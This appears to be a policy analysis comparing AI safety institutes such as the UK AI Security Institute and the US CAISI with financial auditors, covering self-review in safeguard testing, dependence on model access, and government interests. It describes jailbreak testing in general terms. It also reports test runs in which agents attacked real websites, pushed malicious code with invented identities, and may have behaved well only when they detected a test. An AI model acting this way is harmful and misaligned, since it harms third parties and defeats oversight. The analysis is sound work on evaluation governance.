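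If AISI has published nothing about a model, a reader cannot tell whether the tests went well, whether AISI kept a bad result private, or whether it ran any tests at all. The developer may have withheld the model from AISI, as Anthropic did before releasing Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### The offer of November 2026

The gap between institutes' reports and audit opinions may narrow. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it. He relied on a letter from AISI, which the government published the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted AISI's judgement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate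 for much more capable systems. AISI had spent years helping companies improve some of those techniques, so this judgement hardly promoted its own work.

Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI on new standards. He also offered AISI's expertise "to support them with independent evaluation of their AI models", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The offer combines AISI's two roles. The announcement did not make clear whether AISI would evaluate more models itself or help companies arrange evaluations by others. These two options would create quite different conflicts of interest.

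The proposed international standards could matter more than the offer. AISI was to publish details of them before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham wanted countries to agree that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. If a standard were accepted, AISI could report whether a safeguard met it, and a customer or minister could act on that report without understanding the tests. Such a report would be much closer to an audit opinion. It would also make AISI's earlier help more of a problem, because AISI might have advised the company on how to pass.

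Burnham did not propose making evaluation compulsory, requiring AISI to publish every result or making it liable for mistakes. The Budget provided another £500 million, which must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Other bodies may eventually issue the opinions. MPs have called for a separate regulator, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that AISI help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's national accreditation service could then certify. Their proposal would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. AISI would then vouch for the competence of the testing firms instead of the developers' safeguards.

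In the United States, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Such an auditor would resemble an accounting firm more closely than CAISI does, including in its dependence on the client. The Federation of American Scientists had complained in September that safety claims relied entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by testers they had selected (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, 2026). The institutes also test models, but companies choose whether to give them access. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI (*Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

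### How far outsiders rely on the reports

Premise 3 is that outsiders rely on an institute's assessments much as they rely on audits. Their need for them is similar. A hospital that buys an AI system can't inspect the developer's safeguards, just as a shareholder can't inspect a company's books, and both have reason to doubt what the company tells them. Raconteur advised businesses to consider AISI's findings when choosing a supplier.

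Developers also benefit from the institutes' reputation. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names AISI and CAISI among the "independent organizations" that have tested its models, and OpenAI used AISI's favourable view to support its account of its safeguards. Companies would have little reason to mention such tests if they thought nobody trusted the testers.

Outsiders cannot rely on an institute, as they can on an auditor, for a regular opinion against a known standard from someone who answers for mistakes, so Premise 3 holds only weakly today. When AISI reports a successful attack, the developer can repeat it, so readers need not take AISI's impartiality entirely on trust. They depend on that impartiality far more when AISI judges that a safeguard has improved, because they cannot see how hard the testers tried or what they left out. Of all an institute's work, these judgements most resemble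 an unqualified audit opinion and are most likely to be discredited by a history of helping the developer.

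## Testing safeguards that the institute helped to improve

Suppose an AI institute breaks a developer's filter, explains how it did so and suggests a repair. The developer changes the filter, and the institute tests it again and reports that it is much harder to break. Much of premise 2 depends on whether the second test is self-review, because self-review is the part of the audit comparison that does not require the developer to pay the institute.

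The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an international code of ethics for the profession. Its *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) contains a more exact test than American law does. A firm that wants to sell a service to a company it audits must consider whether the results could affect the accounts or the controls behind them, and whether the audit team will evaluate or rely on judgements the firm made while providing the service. If there is a risk of both, the service may create a "self-review threat", and the code bars the firm from providing it to public interest entities, which include listed companies.

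The institute's suggested repair meets both conditions, with the safeguard in place of the accounts. The suggestion affects the safeguard, and the institute evaluates the suggestion when it tests the safeguard again. It might then misjudge the repair because it is reluctant to fault its own advice (a problem of motive), or because it looks in the same places as before and misses the same flaws (a problem of knowledge).

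### Reluctance to fault one's own advice

If a fix fails, the institute that suggested it has to report that its own advice was poor. Its staff may also check the fix less carefully. IESBA warns that auditors may be less sceptical of internal audit work by their own firm than of the same work by outsiders. It describes this as a risk rather than a finding, but the concern is consistent with the experiments in which advisers favoured their own side without noticing. Similarly, a tester might accept a colleague's assurance that a filter handles foreign languages, but check the same assurance if it came from the developer.

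An institute has a stronger motive to judge a safeguard favorably when its advice was specific. If it said only that a filter ignores text hidden in pictures, the developer is to blame for a bad repair, but the institute shares the blame if the developer followed its exact instructions for extracting the text. Public credit adds to the motive, because once a company has announced that the institute's help made its safeguards stronger, a report that they are weak embarrasses both.

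### Missing the same flaws twice

An institute with no such motive could still produce a misleading result. For example, a team might get dangerous questions past a filter by writing them in cipher, then suggest that the developer decode messages before filtering them. When the team returns, it might try a dozen other ciphers and find that they all fail. It would not try splitting a dangerous question into ten harmless ones if nobody on the team had thought of that on either visit.

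Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula for shared misses of this kind. If check A misses a flaw with probability pA, and check B misses it with probability pB, the chance that the flaw escapes both is

pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two checks miss exactly the same flaws.

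If each check misses 10% of flaws and the misses are unrelated, the chance that a flaw escapes both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If the correlation between the misses, ρ, is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.045, which raises the chance to 0.055. The second check then lets through more than five times as many flaws as an unrelated check would. If ρ is 1, the chance is 0.1, and the second check catches none of the flaws that the first missed.

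These numbers are only illustrative. The formula is ordinary statistics and holds for any two checks, but Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper concerns AI systems that audit other AI systems, often with the same underlying model. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for such systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges, from seven model families, that was equivalent to only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. But those judges were scoring text, and nobody seems to have measured ρ for the human testers at an AI institute.

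Once a developer has repaired the flaws that a team found, the same team is likely to miss a larger share of the remaining flaws than its overall miss rate suggests. Suppose the first test finds 900 of 1,000 flaws and the developer repairs them all, leaving the 100 that the team overlooked. With ρ at 0.5, the returning team would overlook 55 of those, while a team with the same miss rate whose misses were unrelated to the first team's would overlook only 10. A new team that missed 55% of all flaws would do as well on the second test as the returning team, provided its misses were also unrelated to the first team's.

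Sending the same team back repeatedly would not help much. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, some misses come from a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and the rest are independent. With the numbers above, the blind spot could contain as many as 53 of the 1,000 flaws, and the team would miss those however often it returned. Real testers are probably less rigid than those in the model, since they read about new attacks and hire new colleagues between rounds.

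A new team's mistakes would not be entirely independent of the first team's either. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a computer program, written independently to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everybody. Some attacks on a filter are probably also hard for everybody to think of, so a new team would find some but not all of the 45 extra flaws.

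The returning team also knows the system better, as AISI did after months with OpenAI's safeguards. If that experience cut the team's miss rate to 5% and ρ stayed at 0.5, about 38 of the 1,000 flaws would escape both tests. That is down from 55, but still more than the 10 that would escape if an unrelated team without the experience ran the second test.

An institute that gave no advice and told the developer only how each version of a filter scored would have the same blind spots, so a ban on helping would not remove them. Helping adds another problem because the developer builds the repair around the institute's attacks. OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found both to improve its monitoring systems and to measure them. A better score on those attacks is a real gain, but it is weak evidence about attacks that AISI did not think of.

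Varying the method of attack should lower the correlation, because automated attacks and human testers are likely to miss different flaws. AISI found those jailbreaks partly by hand and partly with automated techniques. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That search may well have covered some of what the human testers missed, but OpenAI was checking its own product, which brings back the problem of motive.

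### The case for joining help and assessment

Red-teamers have a good answer to the charge that they will go easy on safeguards they advised on, because finding a flaw is largely the same work as helping to fix it. To prove that a filter can be broken, an institute has to produce a working attack, and a developer who sees that attack learns much of what it needs to fix the filter. The UK AI Security Institute says its safeguard work is meant both to assess safeguards and to improve them, and this dual purpose rests on that overlap. To assess safeguards without helping to improve them, the institute would have to hide the attack from the company best able to stop it while the public kept using the product.

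*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends even closer cooperation through purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together to simulate attacks, detect them and make repairs. The agenda argues that this yields richer findings than separate teams do, because defenders can learn from an attack and adapt immediately. For formal audits of AI security, however, it suggests considering whether to separate auditing from advice. The two recommendations are consistent if purple-teaming is meant to improve a system and an audit is meant to tell outsiders how good it is.

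Other people can also check whether an attack works. Testing whether a prompt makes a model write malicious software takes little judgement, unlike deciding whether a company's accounts fairly present its position. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, then repairs the weakness and retests. If an institute invented an attack, others would soon discover it.

An accountant who finds a mistake in bookkeeping that his own firm did for a client has bad news for his colleagues as well as the client. A red team, however, earns its reputation by breaking safeguards, so a tester who defeats a fix she suggested has a new result to report. If anything, she may be tempted to exaggerate a small flaw.

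IESBA partly accepts this argument in its code for accountants. It makes an exception to its ban for advice on matters that arise during an audit, such as recommending better controls after finding weak ones. The self-review threat remains, but IESBA tolerates it, presumably because an auditor who could not discuss the faults he found would be of little use.

But the red-teamers' answer is about successful attacks, and a failed attack proves little about whether a safeguard works. If CAISI had stopped when it thought that nobody could exploit the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, it could have reported in good faith that the product's protections had held. CAISI used its judgement in deciding to continue, and outsiders would have had no way of knowing if it had decided to stop.

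A finding of no jailbreaks also depends on the test's scope and the testers' effort. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for AISI's test of GPT-5.5. This did not weaken the finding, because AISI found a jailbreak that worked. If every attack had failed, the result would have covered only the requests that OpenAI had thought to include. Similarly, if AISI's testers had stopped an hour before they found the jailbreak, they would have reported none.

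AISI's verdict that OpenAI's safeguards were "substantially strengthened" does not quantify the improvement. Publishing how many hours testers needed to find a jailbreak before and after the repairs would be more informative. Even that figure would be ambiguous, since testers get faster as they learn a system and slower as they run out of ideas.

The argument about standing also leaves out the people who run the institute. A tester may want to break the filter, while a director who must justify the partnership to ministers may prefer to announce that the filter has improved. An institute whose stated purpose includes helping developers can count either result as a success. So the red-teamers' answer is convincing when an institute reports a weakness, but much less so when it reports that a safeguard has become strong.

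### Retesting a repair

Whether an institute would pass the auditors' test depends on what it did before it assessed the safeguard. An institute that only reported a flaw, recommended a repair and tested the result would pass, because the SEC and IESBA both let auditors recommend better controls. The case is harder if the developer cannot judge the advice, because IESBA tells firms to consider how expert the client's staff are and how far the client decides the important questions itself.

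An institute that passes the auditors' test for independence may still overlook weaknesses in a safeguard it helped to improve. Its retest can show that the original attack no longer works, and the developer can confirm this by running the attack again. The retest is weaker evidence that the filter is now hard to break, because that claim relies on the institute's ability to think of new attacks, and it is likely to miss the same kinds it missed before.

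Still, a retest by the same institute is better than none. AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external testing campaigns, but readers could not tell from this whether it blocked the one AISI had found. A rule against self-review that stopped institutes from retesting repairs would leave the public with the same uncertainty every time.

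### Rating a filter designed together

Suppose the institute's biologists list the topics a filter should block and decide how suspicious a message must be before the filter stops it. The developer's engineers build the filter to that design, and a year later the institute reports that the filter stops 98% of dangerous requests. Neither AISI nor CAISI has publicly described doing this, but this hypothetical case is the one that most clearly fails.

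The SEC's ban on designing a client's controls would rule out testing safeguards that the institute helped to improve. IESBA's code likewise forbids auditors of public interest entities from designing or implementing computer systems that form part of the controls over financial reporting. Showing that the developer had made all the final decisions would not be enough, because the code requires that of any firm working on a client's systems and bans self-review as well. Nor could the institute argue that its contribution was small, because the code's express prohibitions apply regardless of how material the results are to the accounts.

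The problem of knowledge is at its worst here. Calculating the 98% requires a set of dangerous requests, and the institute's biologists would probably compile it using the same understanding of danger that they used to design the filter. If they forgot a laboratory technique when they wrote the list, they are likely to forget it again when they write the test. For such flaws, ρ is close to 1 and the test adds almost nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly point out that even a checking program that contains no AI can share an error with the system it checks, if the people who wrote the program and the people who set up the system misunderstood the task in the same way.

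The failure is limited to the filter. The institute could still measure how good the same developer's model is at cyber attacks, because its work on the filter would not affect the result. The SEC limits its rule in the same way, with an exception for work that the auditor will not have to audit.

### Lending a method to the developer's case

Joint research is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an institute and a developer's scientists publish a method for estimating how long an expert would need to break a safeguard. The developer later applies the method to its own product and cites the score as evidence that the product is safe. Institutes do work with companies on measurement, and NIST describes CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as helping to "bolster measurement of AI security".

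If the institute never assesses the product, there is no self-review, whatever the developer does with the paper. Self-review becomes a concern if the institute later gives its own verdict on the developer's claim. The SEC would probably allow this, since it lets auditors advise on actuarial methods but not produce the valuation, and here the developer produced the score.

IESBA's code is stricter. Both conditions for a self-review threat are met, because the joint research affects the evidence under assessment and the institute's testers would have to evaluate or rely on judgements built into the method, such as who counts as an expert. The exception for advice would not apply, because the method came from a research project, not an assessment. By analogy, an institute under IESBA's code could not do both the joint research and the assessment. One could object that a published method is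 not a service to one company. This objection is fairly strong if the institute wrote the method for everyone and the developer only contributed, but weaker if the two designed it around the developer's own product.

The institute would break either set of rules if it argued the developer's case. When an auditor has investigated a matter for a client's audit committee, the SEC lets the client's lawyers use the report in a later legal dispute. The auditor may testify about its work but may not provide further services for the dispute. An institute in the same position could explain what the method measures and where it is unreliable, but could not defend the developer's conclusion that the product is safe.

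Different testers would not fully solve the problem of knowledge. If the method doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several weeks, everyone who uses it will miss them, including people who had no part in designing it. A second assessor would need a different method as well as different staff.

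## Dependence without fees

An accounting firm that offends a client can lose that client's fees, but AISI doesn't face this risk with Anthropic or OpenAI because taxpayers fund it. However, an assessor can depend on the assessed party for anything that party can withhold, and an AI institute needs developers to let it test their models before release. AISI learned in September 2026 how easily it could lose that access.

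### Who pays the institutes

The British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, whose author concluded that the institute "lacks commercial conflicts of interest". That fairly describes its core budget. AISI's testers do not bring in revenue from developers, so none of them is in the position of Robert Allgyer, whose pay at Andersen depended partly on what the firm billed Waste Management.

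AI companies help fund at least one programme that AISI runs. The Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, began in 2025 with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. Amazon contributed computing credits, and OpenAI later added money. The fund makes grants to outside researchers, so the money does not pay for AISI's tests. But AISI still benefits from support that companies it assesses could withdraw, and a reasonable outsider would want to know about it.

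Free use of models is probably worth more to AISI than the grants. A model months from release with its safeguards switched off has no market price, and only its developer can supply it.

### The models withheld in September 2026

AISI evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", Narayan told Parliament on behalf of the technology department (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This worked well for almost three years. In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

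On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times first reported this, and according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Comparable American organisations did get access.

Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Its launch announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Greek news report *ΗΠΑ*, from enikos.gr, said the company was also coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

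Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the stated reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

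A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The claim seems to conflict with AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its September release, unless American testers had already finished with it. It is also unclear how far the companies complied. Anthropic appeared to have followed the request with Mythos 5.1, but British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to other models.

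AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, discussed the missing model in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he added that AISI spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He credited AISI's "trusted relationships" with allowing it to test the models that marked the largest jumps in capability.

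The letter makes it less likely that Anthropic had singled out AISI. It is also tactful about Anthropic, which had just refused AISI a model. One would expect that tact from a director who hopes to receive the company's next model.

The general restriction seems to have been brief. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) recounts a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The same month Kanishka Narayan, who had become minister for AI, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say whether AISI had ever received Mythos 5.1. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any such arrangement would last.

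### AISI's findings of August 2026

In August, shortly before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI published unflattering findings from a July exercise in which agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models were supposed to break into simulated computer networks. Eastern Eye reported that 10 of 122 systems (probably test runs, not separate models) targeted real websites instead. One model wrote malicious software and used invented identities to try to persuade the owners of a software project to install it. Another switched to Danish after working out an administrator's nationality.

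AISI admitted it should not have given the models unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It suspended testing of Mythos and reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator.

The refusals came after these findings, but no source shows that the findings prompted them, and there is some evidence against it. AISI had also criticised OpenAI's agents, yet OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had published no such findings, yet it did not get Mythos 5.1 either, only the older Mythos 5, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The US had also restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, before AISI ran the July exercise.

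Losing access to Mythos 5.1 did not make AISI noticeably less critical either. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published reviews of what Mythos 5 had done in the July exercise. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), AISI found that the model continued its attacks even after it repeatedly received information that the targets were real people uninvolved in the test. When Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

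Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. But they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have detected the tests. The second explanation is much less comfortable for a developer, because a model that behaves well only in tests may misbehave in use. An institute anxious to please would probably have avoided disagreeing publicly on that point.

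### Whether access does the work of a fee

A client can influence its auditor without dismissing it, as long as the auditor fears dismissal. Fear of losing access to models could work the same way. Even if nobody meant to punish AISI in September, its staff learned what it is like to go without a model, and that may affect how they word the next report.

Losing access threatens an individual tester less than losing a fee would. At Andersen, the partners who made the decisions also benefited from Enron's money. An AISI tester who loses access to a model loses interesting work, but presumably no pay. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can use it as any customer can. AISI depends on the developer mainly for models before release, versions without safeguards, and inside information about how safeguards work. Mythos 5.1 was an exception because it never went on general sale.

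Access to a company's models may matter more to the institute as a whole than any one client's fees matter to an accounting firm. Enron's fees were a tiny share of Andersen's revenue, and it could have looked for other clients to replace them. If five companies build the most advanced models, an institute that falls out with one of them loses access to a fifth of its field and cannot get that company's models anywhere else.

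A developer also risks little by refusing to work with an institute. A listed company must have an auditor, and investors are likely to ask questions if the auditor leaves. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI and faced some bad press but no legal penalty. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent".

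A developer can also limit access without refusing it. It can supply the model a week late, leave out a design document or switch off fewer safeguards, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. Dependence on access is therefore harder to observe than dependence on fees, which companies have to publish.

But developers have reasons to keep the institutes involved. Skilled testers attack their safeguards for free, and developers can cite the institute's name when they describe their products. The British government says AISI works with companies to "assess model safeguards and suggest mitigations", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. A company that shut AISI out would lose those suggestions.

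Consulting made auditors more dependent on their clients because it brought in more of the clients' money, so a ban on consulting reduced the dependence. An institute's help, by contrast, is closer to something it offers in exchange for access. If AISI stopped helping developers with their safeguards, it would need their models as much as before and would have less to offer in return. Dependence on access is therefore a weak argument for making institutes stop helping, and a better one for giving them a legal right of access to the models.

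### Private evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, shows that an evaluator can feel this pressure without taking fees. It accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it works with unreleased models and uses companies' products without paying for all the computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

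Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, put it more bluntly at a California Senate hearing in late 2026, saying that AI auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quoted the remark and also reported a state panel's proposal to revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence.

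The remark is good evidence that the pressure exists, since METR gains nothing by admitting it, but it is not evidence that METR has softened a finding. On Moore and colleagues' account, METR's staff might not notice if they had softened one.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to evaluate its Astra model, but SecureBio ended up with four. According to AEF-1, an evaluators' standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut down its tests and publicly disclosed that it had done so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

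AISI seems to be in a stronger position. It worked with OpenAI's safeguards for months in 2025, and it can pay its staff whether or not a company cooperates. Its findings also go to ministers, whom developers may not want to annoy. But METR's admission applies to AISI too, because it also needs unreleased models that only developers can provide.

Accenture's conflict is much more like Andersen's. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. An institute that only wants to see the next model looks fairly independent by comparison.

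### Staff from the companies and confidentiality

AISI has hired technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from universities and AI safety organisations. Many took a pay cut, according to the Bloomberg Opinion column. That suggests they care about the work, but it also means many could earn more by going back. A tester who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though AISI's budget doesn't depend on it.

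A public body would struggle to do this work without such people. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies before. Audit firms face the same problem on a larger scale, and the American rules require a cooling-off period for auditors who take senior financial jobs at a client. An equivalent rule for an institute would cover testers who leave to join a developer whose safeguards they have assessed.

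Britain has had one recent dispute over such a move, although it did not involve AISI. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. They decided he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not pass on what he learned at ARIA.

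Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned on 6 September, writing that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told the committee in a letter that Clifford had agreed to stay for two months while the government found a successor, and that ARIA was barred from any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime.

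The safeguards may well have prevented actual bias, but they did not satisfy outsiders. The government had privately accepted the safeguards a month before outsiders could object.

AISI's staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because it protects developers' trade secrets and keeps criminals from getting working attacks. But if a manager softened a report to keep a developer friendly, the tester who drafted it might not be free to tell anyone outside AISI. The columnist found that staff discuss their worries about new AI systems only "behind closed doors". An accounting firm also owes its clients confidentiality, but the PCAOB can inspect its working papers.

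### The state as an interested party

Audit rules are designed for cases where pressure on the auditor comes from the company being audited and the government enforces the rules from outside. An AI institute is part of a government, and that government may want something from the developers. The closest parallel in auditing is private equity investment in accounting firms, which regulators have only recently begun to examine.

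The British government has committed £1.6 billion to the country's own AI capabilities, with £500 million for stakes in British AI firms and the rest for hardware. The stakes create little conflict for AISI at present, because Britain has no major developer and the fund backs early-stage companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach* (2026). If one of those companies grew large enough for AISI to test, the government would own part of a company that its institute was judging.

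The government's wish for investment from foreign developers is a more immediate concern. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which gave AISI its present name, also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, dividing her time between the two jobs. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) describes the new job partly in terms of economic growth. The arrangement gives the Prime Minister an adviser who understands the risks, but it also puts someone whose job is partly to support economic growth near the top of a body whose findings could delay a product.

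Diplomacy gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with developers. In September 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety and Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between nations when news of the White House's request broke. British officials played down its effect. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street. Those plans would be much less persuasive if AISI could not get access to the models.

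The same ambition could also push AISI towards alarm. A Prime Minister who wants an international agreement benefits from a warning that AI may soon escape human control. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), signed by AISI's two directors, contained such a warning, and Burnham himself asked AISI to publish it. Nothing suggests that he influenced the directors' conclusion, which was reasonable and which they called "highly uncertain". But the audit bans mostly guard against an assessor who is too lenient, and a government can have reasons to prefer a harsh result.

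National security was a third government interest. When the US government asked to see new models first, AISI's access depended on a foreign government as well as on the developers. The American ban on consulting does not address such pressure, because it deals with ties between an accounting firm and its client. Some British officials feared a wider protectionist shift, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described concern that the US government alone would review the most advanced models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious".

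CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*. An American developer that refused CAISI would risk offending a government that can block its exports, so CAISI probably has less to fear from any one company. But CAISI belongs to an administration that wants American developers to succeed, and it would need some courage to embarrass one.

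### Public money and parliamentary scrutiny

An institute has protections against these pressures that an accounting firm lacks. Its money comes from a budget that developers do not control, and its ministers answer to an elected parliament. If AISI's leaders favoured a company, they could not expect a share of its profits, and exposure could end their careers. However, public funding protects the institute only from developers, because the budget is set by ministers, who have interests in investment and diplomacy.

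Ministers have said little about access. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested". In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld its model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

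Parliament's committees have had mixed success. Byrne's committee asked in July 2026 to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI took almost two months to respond and then proposed a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." On 23 September Narayan (2026) welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security. Clifford resigned two days after the other committee's letter, although he did not say that the letter was the reason.

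Clifford's new job was public, so members of Parliament could see the conflict and object to it. They could also ask about Mythos 5.1 because a newspaper had reported that it was missing. It would be much harder to detect a finding that AISI had toned down to protect its access. Members would need someone able to repeat AISI's tests, as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

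## Public bodies that both advise and assess

An accounting firm earns money from both audits and consulting, so it is an awkward model for an AI institute that charges developers nothing. Public bodies that advise the organisations they assess may be a closer comparison. American government auditors, the European Union's medicines regulator and the US workplace-safety programme have each had to decide how far to separate advice from assessment. Each separates something different, and each relies on legal backing that AI institutes mostly lack.

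### Government auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and also writes the standards that other auditors of public programmes follow. These standards, known as the Yellow Book, cover government auditors and private firms that audit public bodies. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025. According to GAO, its major changes concern how audit organisations manage quality, so the approach to independence is not new.

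The law for private auditors is mainly a list of banned services. The Yellow Book also bans some services, but it mostly relies on auditors to identify anything that could bias their judgement, weigh how serious each threat is alone and together with others, and apply safeguards to reduce it. They have done enough when a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that they are independent. If no safeguard achieves that, they should turn down the audit or stop it.

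GAO's list of threats to auditor independence includes self-interest, self-review and familiarity with the client, which private auditors also know well. GAO adds political or ideological bias, taking over management's role, undue outside influence, and the auditor's own position within government. Undue influence can occur without a fee, for example when someone interferes with the scope of an audit, sets unreasonable time limits or threatens to replace an auditor over a disagreement. A developer that cut testing short, or withheld its next model after an unwelcome report, would put much the same pressure on an AI institute. GAO also sees a self-interest threat when auditors discover a significant error in their own earlier work for the client, whether or not anyone paid for that work.

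Some non-audit services disqualify the auditor regardless of safeguards, including much the same management, monitoring and system-design work that the SEC bans. But auditors may give informal advice and share best practices during an audit. They may also develop standards and methods for use throughout government, which GAO thinks would generally not threaten independence. AISI's published example of a safety case would probably count as this kind of work.

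Like the SEC, GAO lets auditors recommend a fix for a weakness, but it counts preparing management's plan to correct the weakness as a threat to independence. An institute following this rule should be wary of writing a developer's correction plan.

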